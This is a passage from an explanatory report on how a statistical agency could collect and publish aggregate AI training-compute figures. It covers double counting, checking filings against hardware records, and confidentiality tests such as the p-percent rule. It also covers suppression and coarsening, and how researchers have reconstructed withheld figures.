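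Renting can also cause double counting. Suppose a developer trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a cloud company's chips. If both companies report it as training compute, the total rises by 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simplest solution is for the developer to report the training and the cloud company to report how much computing it sold to each customer. The agency would add up only the developers' reports and check them against the cloud companies' figures.

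When one company modifies another's model, the EU treats it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original counts as one of the most capable models and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The new provider has to document only its own changes. This keeps the original training from being reported twice in a statistical total, but modifications below the threshold go unreported. If five companies each used 30% of the original compute to modify a model, they would together use 1.5 times the original compute, and none would have to file.

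Any national series has trouble covering companies outside its jurisdiction. The EU covers foreign providers that place models on its market, and the European Commission generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not always exempt a company. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells. A US agency could more easily collect filings from companies that are based in the United States or train models there. It would have to label its total accordingly, since the total would omit a Chinese developer with no American business or chips.

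Two governments could also reveal a company's confidential figure by publishing overlapping totals. If the EU published a total for the American developers and Mistral, and the United States published one for the same American developers, anyone could subtract the second from the first to get Mistral's figure. The two governments would need to agree on what each could safely release.

### Checking the filings

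*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed compute rules and found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. The most practical check is to calculate training compute in two ways, once from parameters and tokens and once from chips and running time.

Suppose a developer reports 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from its parameter and token counts, and its cloud bills show that it rented 10,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would have performed 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of full speed, so the agency would expect a figure between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.2 × 10²⁵. The reported figure is below this range, so the agency would ask what else the chips were doing.

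The developer might have a good answer, such as that the rules exclude failed runs. But hardware records cover everything the chips did, so each exclusion makes a filing harder to check against them, which is a strong argument for a broad definition of what to count.

The method cannot catch small understatements, because the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 models for which Erben and colleagues had both. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold gap as evidence that a company had broken the rules. For gaps between these sizes, an agency could look at electricity use or investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. To find undeclared runs, regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters and protect employees who report violations. Cloud records are less useful when the cloud company and the developer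 are the same business, as at Google. EU officials would also need other governments' help to obtain records from data centres outside Europe, which make up about three-quarters of the world's total.

Since August 2026, the EU has had stronger powers, including the power to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers where those fail. A small team could query implausible filings from a dozen developers,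 but it could not audit every training run.

### When the definition changes

If an agency counted only pre-training in its first year and adopted the Commission's broader rule in its second, a developer that trained the invented model from the table in the first year and an identical one in the second would see its figure rise from 6 to 10.5. That is a 75% increase with no growth in computing, which statisticians call a break in the series. Changing the threshold can have a similar effect on counts. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's draft guidelines set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²² FLOP and the final version raised it to 10²³. An agency that had started counting under the draft would have reported a sudden fall in the number of models when it switched to the final version.

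The usual remedy is to publish both versions for at least one period. When the United States adopted a new classification of industries in 1997, the Census Bureau published tables that connected that year's economic census to the old categories. Before introducing a redesigned household employment survey in 1994, US statisticians ran it alongside the old one for a year and a half. The overlap lets users separate the effect of the new method from real change and adjust earlier years using the ratio between the two versions, which is 1.75 in the example.

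That ratio holds only while developers divide their compute in the same way. If reinforcement learning in the example grew from 2.5 to 6 while pre-training stayed at 6, a series for pre-training alone would show no growth, even when multiplied by 1.75. An agency can avoid this problem by asking for each component on a separate line from the start. It could then recalculate past totals under any later definition that used the same components.

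With few respondents, overlapping series can also reveal a company's confidential figure. Totals under the Commission's rule and under Erben and colleagues' rule differ by the compute that developers used to generate private synthetic data. If only one developer generated such data, anyone could find its figure by subtraction.

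## Testing whether a total reveals one company's figure

After an agency adds up comparable filings, it has to check every cell of the table it plans to publish. When several companies contribute to a cell, a reader who wants one company's figure has to guess what the others reported. Massell (2006), in *Using Uncertainty Intervals to Analyze Confidentiality Rules for Magnitude Data in Tables*, says agencies' confidentiality rules most often rely on this source of uncertainty. The agencies test whether each cell has enough uncertainty to protect the individual companies' figures.

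Two more counties from the invented state will serve as examples. Four hardware chains operate in each county.

| Sales ($ million) | Largest chain | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Fern | 60 | 35 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

### Counting the respondents

The simplest test sets a minimum number of respondents, usually three, because that is the smallest number at which no respondent acting alone can work out another's exact figure.

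A higher minimum protects against respondents who pool their figures. To stop a group from working out another respondent's figure exactly, a cell needs at least two more respondents than the group has members. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the EU-funded *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a cell and so could work out the fourth's figure.

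The chapter still advises against a minimum above three in most cases, because an agency rarely knows how many figures a reader might already have. If 99 of the 100 companies in a cell published their figures in their accounts, anyone could subtract those from the total to find the hundredth, and preventing this would require a minimum of 101. This is a good objection for an industry with thousands of firms, but if there were only a dozen, an agency could check what each had already made public.

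Elm and Fern both pass, with four respondents each. But counting respondents prevents only exact disclosure. A mining region might have one giant company that makes 99% of the sales and 50 tiny ones that make the rest. The cell has 51 respondents, but its total is almost exactly the giant's figure.

### Limiting the largest shares

The dominance rule deals with the giant. An agency chooses a number of companies, n, and a percentage, k. If x₁ is the largest company's figure, x₂ the second largest and so on, and X is the total, the cell fails when

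x₁ + … + xₙ > (k ÷ 100) × X

With n = 1 and k = 75, a cell fails if one company accounts for more than 75% of it. The largest chain has 60% of sales in both Elm and Fern, so both counties pass. Both counties would also get the same result under any other limit on the largest share.

Yet the largest chain is much more exposed in Fern. The second-largest chain there can subtract its own 35 from 100 to learn that its rival sold at most 65, which is close to the true figure of 60. In Elm the same subtraction gives 75, a poor estimate of 60. *Magnitude tabular data* gives a more extreme example, in which two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest share is well below a 90% limit, but the second company can estimate the first's figure to within 2%.

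A limit on the combined share of the two largest companies would distinguish the counties, since the top two chains have 85% of sales in Elm and 95% in Fern. Most agencies that address this problem now prefer to measure the error in the rival's estimate directly.

### The p-percent rule

Call everything that the two largest companies did not contribute the remainder, R. When the second-largest company subtracts its own figure from the total, it gets

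X − x₂ = x₁ + R

So its estimate of the largest company's figure is too high by exactly R. The agency decides that no company should be able to estimate another's figure to within p percent, and the cell fails when

R < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The agency needs to check only this pair of companies, because a cell that protects the largest company from the second-largest also protects every other company from any single rival. When one company estimates another's figure in the same way, its error is the sum of the remaining companies' figures. That sum is smallest when the two companies are the largest in the cell, and it is smallest as a percentage of the target's figure when the target is the largest company. In Elm, for example, the largest chain's estimate of the second-largest is 40, which is 60% too high.

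With p set at 15, the remainder must be at least 15% of 60, which is 9. In Elm the remainder is 10 + 5 = 15, so the cell passes. In Fern it is 3 + 2 = 5, so the cell fails.

The rule makes a separate minimum of three respondents unnecessary, because a cell with one or two has no remainder and always fails. It also limits the largest company's share. If one company has more than 87% of the total, the others combined have less than 15% of its figure, so the cell fails regardless of how many there are.

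A dominance rule for the two largest companies is similar, but it compares the remainder with the whole total instead of with the largest company's figure, so it withholds some cells unnecessarily. In an example from *Magnitude tabular data*, two companies contribute 52,000 and 50,000 to a total of 110,000. The second can estimate the first's figure only as 60,000, which is 15.4% too high, so the cell passes a p-percent rule with p = 10. But it fails the equivalent two-company limit of 90.9%, because the two companies account for 92.7% of the total. The chapter recommends the p-percent rule for this reason. An agency switching from a two-company limit of k percent can set p at 100 × (100 − k) ÷ k, so a limit of 80% becomes p = 25.

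When companies pool their figures, agencies can adapt the p-percent rule by leaving the whole group's figures out of the remainder. If the second and third chains in Elm worked together, they could subtract their combined sales of 35 from the total of 100 and estimate the largest chain's sales at 65. The remainder would be 5, so Elm would fail the test.

### Allowing for what rivals already know

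The p-percent rule assumes that companies know very little about one another. In effect, the second-largest company knows only that the remainder is somewhere between zero and twice its true size. Companies in the same business can often do better than that, and the pq rule allows for it. Suppose the second-largest company can already estimate the remainder to within q percent. It can subtract that estimate as well as its own figure, which reduces its largest possible error from R to q percent of R. The cell then fails when

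q × R < p × x₁

Elm fails this test if q is 50. Its second-largest chain would know that the two smallest chains together sold between 7.5 and 22.5. Subtracting that range from 75 puts the largest chain's sales between 52.5 and 67.5, which is within 12.5% of the true figure of 60. In the formula, 50 × 15 = 750 is less than 15 × 60 = 900. Elm would pass only if q were 60 or more.

Only the ratio of p to q affects the result. Setting p at 15 and q at 50 is the same as using the ordinary p-percent rule with p = 30. The hard part is judging how much competitors know. That judgement would matter a great deal for AI developers, because outsiders regularly estimate their compute.

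| Test | The cell fails when | Elm | Fern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of three | It has fewer than 3 respondents | Passes | Passes |
| Dominance, one company, 75% | x₁ is more than 75% of X | Passes | Passes |
| Dominance, two companies, 87% | x₁ + x₂ is more than 87% of X | Passes | Fails |
| p-percent, p = 15 | R is less than 15% of x₁ | Passes | Fails |
| pq, p = 15 and q = 50 | 50 × R is less than 15 × x₁ | Fails | Fails |

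*Technical Notes*, an appendix to the US government's manual on disclosure, puts all but the first of these tests into one formula:

S = (x₁ + … + xₙ) − c × (X − x₁ − … − xₛ)

The cell fails when S is above zero. For the p-percent rule, n is 1, s is 2 and c is 100 ÷ p, so S is −40 for Elm and about 27 for Fern. The pq rule has the same n and s, but c is q ÷ p. For the dominance rule, s equals n and c is k ÷ (100 − k).

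If two cells pass one of these tests, their sum passes it too. An agency that has cleared every county therefore doesn't need to test the state total. But a state total can pass even if some of its counties fail.

### Applying the tests to real filings

An agency groups companies by owner before it tests a cell, because grouping can change the result. Suppose the largest chain in Fern filed through two subsidiaries, each with sales of 30. If the agency treated them separately, the five respondents would have sales of 35, 30, 30, 3 and 2. The remainder would be 35, far more than the 5.25 the p-percent rule would require, so Fern would pass. When the agency combines the subsidiaries, the chain's sales are 60 and Fern fails.

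Companies can also agree to let an agency publish a cell that fails the test, but one company's consent may not be enough. In Fern, the agency would need consent from both the largest chain and the chain with sales of 35. If only the largest chain agreed, it could still subtract its own 60 from the published total and estimate its rival's sales at 40, which is 14.3% too high and therefore closer than the 15% limit allows.

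The *Technical Notes* explain what to test when the published number is not a simple total. For an average price weighted by the volume sold, the agency tests the volumes. If it withholds either of two years' totals, it must also withhold the change between them, because readers could calculate the hidden total from the change and the other year's total. When a company doesn't respond and the agency estimates the missing figure from that company's earlier filings, it treats the estimate as the company's own figure, because publishing it could still reveal something about the company.

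Agencies sometimes save work by testing one key item and treating related items the same way. The Census Bureau has done this in several economic censuses. A compute agency could test total FLOP in each cell and use the result to decide whether to publish chip-hours for that cell. But this could withhold chip-hour totals that were safe to publish. It could also publish unsafe ones if the companies' shares of chip-hours differed a lot from their shares of FLOP.

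### The EPA's criteria for greenhouse-gas totals

The four criteria in the EPA's June 2014 notice apply tests of this kind to confidential greenhouse-gas data. The agency drew them up after looking at the methods of the US Geological Survey, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) and its own chemical safety office. EPA would publish a national or regional total only if it met all four criteria:

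1. At least three facilities or suppliers reported the data, and they had no owner or operator in common.
2. No single owner or operator contributed more than x percent of the total.
3. No two owners or operators together contributed more than y percent.
4. No one could work out a facility's or supplier's confidential figure by combining the total with public data or other data that owners and operators were likely to have.

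The second and third criteria are dominance rules, which limit the largest company's share of the total and the combined share of the two largest. The EPA did not propose a p-percent test, so it would rely on the two-company limit to catch a cell like Fern. The fourth criterion has no formula, so officials have to look for other data that a reader could combine with the total, including the EPA's own regional and national figures.

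A total would fail the ownership condition if five facilities reported and one company owned all or part of four of them. Under the same approach, an AI developer and a company with a stake in it might not count as two respondents.

### Why the limits are secret

The EPA does not reveal x or y. It explained that a total might fail the test one year because a dominant company's share was slightly above the limit, then pass the next year because that share had fallen below it. Suppose competitors knew that x was 70, and the EPA withheld the total one year but published a total of 200 the next. They could infer that the company's share was now at most 70% and probably close to it, so its figure was probably a little under 140.

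Knowing the limits can also help readers recover a withheld figure. They can often use the rest of a table to work out the highest and lowest values the figure could have. If that range was 170 to 230 and they knew the agency had left a margin of exactly 15% on either side, the figure would have to be 200.

*Magnitude tabular data* calls it essential to keep the limits confidential, but not every agency has done so. The US Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service has openly used a limit of 60% for the largest respondent. When limits are secret, outsiders can't check whether the agency chose sensible ones or applied them consistently. A company can also calculate its own share of a published total, and if that share is 65%, it knows that x is at least 65. Over several years, the largest respondent in a small industry could learn roughly where the secret limit is.

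### What the EPA adopted and published

The EPA took comments on its proposal until 23 July 2014. The criteria the EPA now lists require four unrelated respondents instead of three, and archived pages show that it had made this change by January 2021. Three companies, instead of two, would therefore have to pool their figures to work out another's exactly. The fourth criterion now covers data likely to be available to the public as well as data likely to be available to owners and operators.

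Under the procedure in the 2014 notice, after a total passes the criteria, the EPA writes to each affected company to say which of the company's figures it intends to combine and at what level. The company then has at least 10 days to ask a court to review the decision before the EPA releases the total. The EPA also has to reapply the criteria to each year's data. In an industry with only a few respondents, a single lawsuit could delay the whole table.

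The notice also proposed publishing totals for individual suppliers of industrial gases, each adding up the gases a named company sold, weighted by their warming effect. The amount of each gas the company supplied had to stay secret, so the criteria applied to products instead of companies. A total had to cover at least two products, and no product's share of it could exceed another secret limit, z. A similar total for a named AI developer could hide the compute of individual models, but it would reveal the developer's overall compute, which may be just as sensitive.

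The EPA's figures for fluorinated gases show how the national criteria have worked. Manufacturers use most of these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and electricity companies use sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) in high-voltage equipment. EPA's *Fluorinated Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Supplies Reported to the GHGRP* explains that all producers must report, as must companies that import or export at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. EPA's *Suppliers of Industrial GHGs and Products Containing GHGs* gives four series of national totals for 2010 to 2023.

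| National total | Years published | Years withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), net supply in bulk | 2010–2021 | 2022 and 2023 |
| SF₆, net supply in bulk | 2010–2023 | None |
| HFCs in products and foams, imports minus exports | 2011–2023 | None |
| SF₆ in equipment, imports minus exports | 2011 and 2013–2023 | 2012 |

The EPA published 51 of the 54 totals, which is a good record for an industry with few large producers. But two of the three missing totals are from by far the largest series, the net supply of HFCs in bulk, which ends in 2021. That year's total was equivalent to 462 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 21 million for SF₆.

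The EPA says only that the two HFC totals did not meet its criteria. It refers readers to separate tables that it publishes under a 2020 law for phasing down HFCs, which cover a slightly different list of gases. The EPA may have withheld the totals because subtracting one total from the other would reveal the supply of the few gases on only one list, which perhaps only one or two companies handle. Or one company's share may have grown too large. The totals had passed the tests for 12 years before they failed, and forecasters who relied on a compute series could lose it in the same way.

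### How other agencies' rules compare

*Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a chapter of the same US manual, describes the rules of 14 agencies. It uses information the agencies supplied or updated in 2004, so some details may have changed. The table compares several of these rules with the EPA's criteria and the European advice.

| Agency or guide | Minimum respondents | Test of large shares |
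|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, economic census | Three, as a result of the p-percent rule | p-percent |
| EIA | Three | pq, sometimes with another test |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service, farm census | Three | p-percent |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service, regular estimates | Three | Dominance |
| Economic Research Service | Three | Largest respondent below 60% |
| EPA, greenhouse gases | Four | Dominance, for one and two companies |
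| *Magnitude tabular data* | Usually three | Recommends p-percent |

According to a note from the 1930 census of business, quoted in *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna, 2019), the Census Bureau generally published figures for industries with three or more establishments but withheld some in which a single establishment was dominant. It isn't clear how the Bureau decided what was dominant. By the 1977 economic census it was using a formal dominance rule with secret limits, which it replaced with the p-percent rule in 2002.

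The agency probably switched because of the dominance rule's weaknesses. A limit on the largest share does not account for what the second-largest company can work out, and a limit on the two largest shares withholds some cells that are safe to publish. The p-percent rule also defines the agency's promise directly, by setting how close anyone should be able to come to a company's true figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the same change at about that time, adopting the p-percent rule for its quarterly count of jobs and wages from 2002 and for its survey of workplace injuries from 2003.

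The National Agricultural Statistics Service applies the p-percent rule to the farm census, which it took over from the Census Bureau in the 1990s, and a dominance rule to its regular reports on crops and livestock. In the regular reports, but not in the farm census, it can publish an unsafe figure if every farm or company at risk agrees. They can withdraw their consent, and the service renews the agreements every five years.

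European countries use much the same tests. National statistical offices generally decide which of their figures are confidential before sending them to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, so there is no single European limit to compare with the American ones. In Ireland, for example, *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, sets out a minimum number of respondents, a dominance rule and a p-percent rule.

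Foreign trade is an exception. European trade tables are so detailed that the usual tests would remove a very large part of them. Statisticians therefore treat a cell as unsafe only if its largest contributor has asked for protection and accounts for more than a set share of the total. *Magnitude tabular data* traces the legal basis for this to a 2004 EU regulation and says that there had been no serious complaints for a long time.

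The EIA publishes some energy supply statistics without applying any disclosure tests. A few large companies account for most of the activity these statistics cover, so withholding every unsafe figure would leave much less useful information about individual states and regions. The agency first announces its plan to skip the tests and asks for public comments. If it goes ahead, it tells companies when it requests their data that some totals may cover fewer than three respondents, or mostly reflect one or two large ones, and that a knowledgeable reader might be able to estimate what a particular company reported.

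## Withholding, grouping and rounding figures that fail

When a cell fails the tests, an agency can suppress it or publish it in less detail, which statisticians call coarsening. If the agency suppresses a cell in a table with totals, it may also have to withhold several safe figures to keep the unsafe one hidden.

### How one unsafe cell hides three others

Here are the invented state's hardware sales again, this time by region and product:

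| Sales ($ million) | Tools | Paint | Timber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| South | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Both regions | 60 | 80 | 40 | 180 |

Suppose one chain makes nearly all of North's tool sales, so the 40 fails the agency's test, and every other cell passes. Withholding the 40 for this reason is called primary suppression.

On its own it achieves nothing. A reader can subtract 30 and 30 from North's total of 100, or subtract South's 20 from the 60 for all tools, and get 40 either way. If the agency also withholds North's paint sales, the first subtraction no longer works but the second does. If it withholds South's tool sales as well, the reader needs one more step. Subtracting South's 50 from the 80 for all paint gives North's paint sales, 30, and then 100 − 30 − 30 gives 40 again. The agency therefore has to withhold South's paint sales too:

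| Sales ($ million) | Tools | Paint | Timber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | D | D | 30 | 100 |
| South | D | D | 10 | 80 |
| Both regions | 60 | 80 | 40 | 180 |

The three extra cells are complementary suppressions. A reader still knows that the two hidden cells in each row add up to 70, that tool sales add up to 60 and that paint sales add up to 80. If North's tool sales are x, then its paint sales are 70 − x, South's tool sales are 60 − x and South's paint sales are 10 + x. None of these can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 60.

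*Data Security Equals Graph Connectivity* treats tables like this one as networks. Each row and column is a point, and each hidden cell is a line joining its row to its column. A reader who has all the totals can generally work out a hidden cell exactly if its line is not part of a loop. With three cells hidden, the lines form a chain, and hiding the fourth closes it into a loop.

The range of possible values for a withheld figure must also be wide enough, because knowing that a figure lies between 39 and 41 is almost as useful as knowing it exactly. *eConfidentiality*, a Census Bureau presentation (Wang 2015), shows how to calculate the protection a cell needs. In one example, a cell of 375 contains a company with sales of 250, another with 100 and a remainder of 25. With p set at 20, the second company's estimate of the first company's sales must be at least 50 too high. If the second company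 knew the total, it could subtract its own sales and get 275, which is only 25 too high. The other 25 has to come from uncertainty about the total, so readers must be unable to rule out a total of 400. The second company would then have to allow for the first having sold 300, which is 20% above the true figure.

### Choosing the cheapest cells to withhold

The agency could also have protected North's tool sales by withholding timber instead of paint. A reader could then use the same arithmetic to place the hidden 40 between 30 and 60. That range is narrower, but the agency withholds less in sales, because South's timber sales are only 10 and its paint sales are 50.

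Computer programs make this choice by giving each cell a weight and looking for the set with the lowest total weight that provides enough protection. In the Census Bureau's program for the 1977 economic census, every cell had a weight of 1, as McKenna recounts. The paint and timber patterns would have tied because each has three extra cells. The bureau later made the weight equal to the cell's value, so the paint pattern would total 30 + 20 + 50 = 100 and the timber pattern 30 + 20 + 10 = 60.

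Timber is the better choice if the agency wants a margin of 15% on either side of the 40, since a range of 30 to 60 covers 34 to 46. For a 30% margin, the range should cover 28 to 52, and 30 to 60 starts too high. The agency could then accept either the drawbacks of the paint pattern or what statisticians call sliding protection, in which the range is wide enough overall but not centred where it should be. Since 1992 the bureau has had an audit program that finds the lowest and highest possible value of every hidden cell and lists the cells with too little protection. At first, staff fixed these by suppressing more cells by hand.

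Minimising the value withheld can make a program hide more cells than it needs to. In another of Wang's examples, a row contains 10, 60 and an unsafe 100 that needs 20 units of protection. The 10 can supply at most 10 units, and the 60 can supply all 20. The program multiplies the units each cell supplies by the cell's value and picks the option with the lowest total. Using both cells gives 10 × 10 + 10 × 60 = 700, and using the 60 alone gives 20 × 60 = 1,200, so the program hides both. A second pass divides by the values instead, which gives about 1.17 for both cells and 0.33 for the 60 alone. The program then drops the 10 from the list of cells to hide, and the bureau can publish it. Staff can also give more weight to cells that users particularly want, so that the program is less likely to hide them. Adjusting weights in this general way saved 505 cells from suppression in the 2010 Annual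 Survey of Manufactures.

Two hidden cells can protect each other and still expose a company that operates in both. In the table above, readers know that North's tool and paint sales add up to 70. If one chain made nearly all of those sales, readers would know roughly what it sold in total. For the 2017 economic census, the bureau began treating the hidden cells in a row or column as one "supercell" and testing each company's total within it. A compute table divided by region would need the same check. If one developer dominated both the American and European cells, hiding them would not protect its combined total if readers could find their sum.

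According to Wang, the bureau's manufacturing statistics by area involve 804,188 linked tables, far too many to process together. In 1992 its staff had to run parts of the economic census through the software repeatedly until each cell was either withheld everywhere or published everywhere. A table of training compute might have only a few dozen cells, so a program could find the optimal set to withhold. It would be harder to find enough safe cells to withhold to protect the unsafe ones.

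Suppression can remove most of a large table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) from employers' unemployment-insurance records. It withholds over 60% of the census's more than 3.6 million cells, according to Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*. Detailed categories lose the most. InContext's *Filling in the holes*, from a research centre at Indiana University, found that 12% of county manufacturing employment in 2016 was hidden in the broadest industry category and 89% in the most detailed ones.

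### Merging, rounding and ranges

Coarsening gives readers an approximate or combined figure instead of a blank. Mather explains in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that it includes merging small areas into larger ones, rounding, and replacing exact figures with ranges. A US government order of June 2026 made it the preferred method for Census Bureau statistics.

Merging is the oldest of these methods. Some tables from the 1905 economic census appear to combine states with few businesses into a row for "all other states". In the hardware table, the agency could merge tools and paint into one column, with a total of 70 for each region. Readers could already work out those totals from the table with the D's, but a merged column is easier to use, and the agency can keep the same grouping every year.

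The EIA publishes the output of natural gas liquids, such as ethane and propane, for groups of states called refining districts. Its *Table 15. Natural Gas Plant Net Production and Stocks of Petroleum Products* gives 2023 output as about 67 million barrels for Indiana, Illinois and Kentucky combined, and about 158 million for Minnesota, Wisconsin and the Dakotas combined. The districts are a long-standing way of dividing up the petroleum industry and were not designed to protect companies, but a combined figure can still conceal the output of a state where only one or two companies process gas.

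How much grouping conceals depends on the relative sizes of the figures combined. The EIA's East Coast district produced 91,000 barrels in 2023 and its Appalachian district produced 254,160,000. Publishing only their sum would hide the East Coast's output, but the sum would be within 0.04% of Appalachia's. To conceal Appalachia's output, the EIA would have to combine it with a figure of similar size, such as the output of part of the Midwest. Likewise, an agency could not hide the largest AI developer's compute by combining it with that of several small developers. When the EIA withholds a figure outright, as in its tables of refinery output, it prints a W.

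Rounding works well for small counts. *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques at the U.S. Census Bureau* (Lauger, Wisniewski and McKenna, 2014) describes the rule for special tables of population data, in which any count from 1 to 7 becomes 4 and larger counts become the nearest multiple of 5. Company figures need much coarser rounding. If one company accounts for all of a published total of 40, and the agency rounds to the nearest 10, readers know that the company's figure is between 35 and 45, within 12.5% of the published total. Rounding to the nearest 20 would widen the range to between 30 and 50.

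The bureau calculates its population totals before rounding, so the rounded parts may not add up to the published total. With company data, a mismatch can help readers narrow down each company's figure. Suppose two companies each report 14, and the agency rounds everything to the nearest 10. It publishes 10, 10 and a total of 30, since 28 rounds up. Each company must have reported less than 15, and together they must have reported at least 25, so each reported more than 10. This halves the range for each company, from 5–15 to 10–15. The agency could avoid this by adding up the rounded figures and publishing a total of 20, but that total would be less accurate.

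A range shows readers how imprecise a figure is. The Census Bureau sometimes prints one in place of the D that marks a withheld figure. For decades it did this in County Business Patterns, its annual count of jobs by industry and county, using letters that ran from A, for 0 to 19 employees, to M, for 100,000 or more. Companies report to the EPA how much of each chemical they make or import, and where an exact national total could reveal a confidential figure, the agency publishes a range such as 1 million to 20 million pounds.

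When a company moves from one published range to the next, outsiders can work out its figure more closely than either range allows. Suppose a county's only paper mill moves from the 20–99 range to the 100–249 range, and the local newspaper reports that it has taken on five people. The mill must have had between 95 and 99 employees before and between 100 and 104 afterwards. An agency can prevent this by publishing one wider range, 20 to 249, for both years, but only if it has not already released the first year's range. Training compute grows so fast that a move between ranges would reveal less. If a developer's yearly total rose past a boundary at 10²⁶ FLOP and outsiders believed it had quadrupled, they would learn only that the earlier figure was between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

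### Rebuilding what agencies withhold

Economists regularly try to fill in withheld figures, usually to get complete data rather than to expose anyone. Their results are the best available evidence of how well suppression works.

Two out of every three employment figures in County Business Patterns were missing when Isserman and Westervelt (2006) tried to reconstruct them. In *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the missing figures for every year from 1975 to 2016. They started from the published range for each hidden cell and required counties to sum to states, states to the nation, and detailed industries to broader ones. They then used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under such constraints, to choose the set of figures closest to the midpoints of the ranges. Each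 year involved 5 to 7 million cells and took about 20 minutes on a university's computing cluster.

Simple subtraction can reveal some withheld figures. In 2010, the bureau reported 33 employees in farming support, forestry and related work in Autauga County, Alabama, including 27 in forestry and logging. It withheld the figure for the only other part, support activities, and gave a range of 0 to 19. Subtracting 27 from 33 gives 6. By then the bureau was also altering published figures slightly, by up to 2% in this case, so the true figure was between 4.7 and 7.3.

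Eckert and colleagues did not compare their results with the true figures, and they warn that the estimates may be wrong. Most of the estimates sit at the midpoint of the published range, which suggests that the totals often did little to narrow that range. In 2017 the Census Bureau made the method harder to use by leaving out cells with fewer than three establishments, so a reader can no longer tell whether a missing industry has two establishments in the county or none.

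In *Bayesian Multiscale Multiple Imputation with Implications to Data Confidentiality*, Holan, Toth and colleagues (2008) estimated hidden wage figures in 11 sets of published QCEW data, and BLS staff compared the estimates with the real figures. The method used both the sums and the fact that a company's payroll rarely changes much from one quarter to the next.

One of their data sets shows why this helps. The BLS had withheld an industry's wages for the second and fourth quarters of 2001 but published $49,201 for the first quarter, $54,039 for the third and $204,177 for the year. Subtraction gives the total for the two hidden quarters, $100,937, but not how it divides between them. Since the other two quarters were close to $50,000, an even split is a good guess, and the method estimated $47,043 and $53,894.

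Accuracy varied across the 11 data sets. In the median one, half the estimates were within 5% of the true value and about a fifth within 1%. In three, every estimate was within 5%. In the least accurate, only a tenth were within 10%, because the BLS had withheld two full years of two series, including the annual totals. These results cover complementary suppressions as well as primary ones, so some of the accurate estimates exposed nobody. Still, an agency that wants a 15% margin around each company's figure could not be comfortable with them. The calculations took a few minutes on a laptop. Holan and colleagues suggest that agencies run the method before each release to find the cells that need more protection.

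Other attempts did much worse. The Indiana centre first used the published totals to narrow the range for each hidden employment figure in the QCEW. It then combined the ends of the range with County Business Patterns data and a prediction based on the number of establishments, and adjusted the results to fit the totals. When it checked its estimates against Indiana's own records, 24% of those for broad industries and around 55% of those for detailed ones were more than 50% off. Carpenter, Van Sandt and Loveridge (2022), in *Measurement error in US regional economic data*, compared reconstructed data sets with unsuppressed federal records. Statistical relationships in the reconstructed data were about 31% too weak for a single period and 50% too weak when the data followed places over time, even at a fairly broad level of detail.

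These findings are compatible, because some cells are easy to recover even when reconstruction is poor across the whole table, as it often is. Researchers care about accuracy across the table, while a company cares about its own cell. The easiest target is a large respondent with steady figures in a table with annual totals. Training compute is less steady than payroll, because a developer may do one enormous run in a year, so a method that relies on smooth trends would probably do worse. But outside estimates of chips and models would give an attacker information that Holan and colleagues did not have.

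Faulty software has also caused suppression to fail completely. In 2011 researchers at the University of the West of England attacked a well-known set of official statistics. Ritchie and Smith (2018) describe the attack in *Confidentiality and linked data* but do not name the statistics. The publisher had protected the tables with Tau-Argus, a program widely used for this purpose. The researchers joined the tables into one large table and repeatedly tightened the upper and lower limits on each suppressed cell until they had recovered every value to the same precision as the published figures.

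The publisher had split a large table by hand into pieces that the software, Tau-Argus, could handle, and links between the pieces revealed the hidden values. Tau-Argus had also used shortcuts that left some cells underprotected. The researchers told both the publisher and its developers. Newer tools can protect much larger tables without splitting them, and Britain's Office for National Statistics now uses these tools for some business and trade figures.

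### Leaks between one release and another

A table that is safe on its own can become unsafe when the agency publishes the next one. The simplest case is a company that files late. Suppose a first total of 100 covers four companies, and a revised total of 112 adds a fifth. Both totals might pass every test, but readers can subtract one from the other to get the fifth company's figure, 12. To catch this, an agency has to treat the difference between the two releases as a cell and test that too. It can then hold the revision until it has other corrections to publish with it. It can also include an estimate for the late company in the first release. If it had estimated 10 and published 110, readers who later saw 112 would learn only that the estimate was 2 too low.

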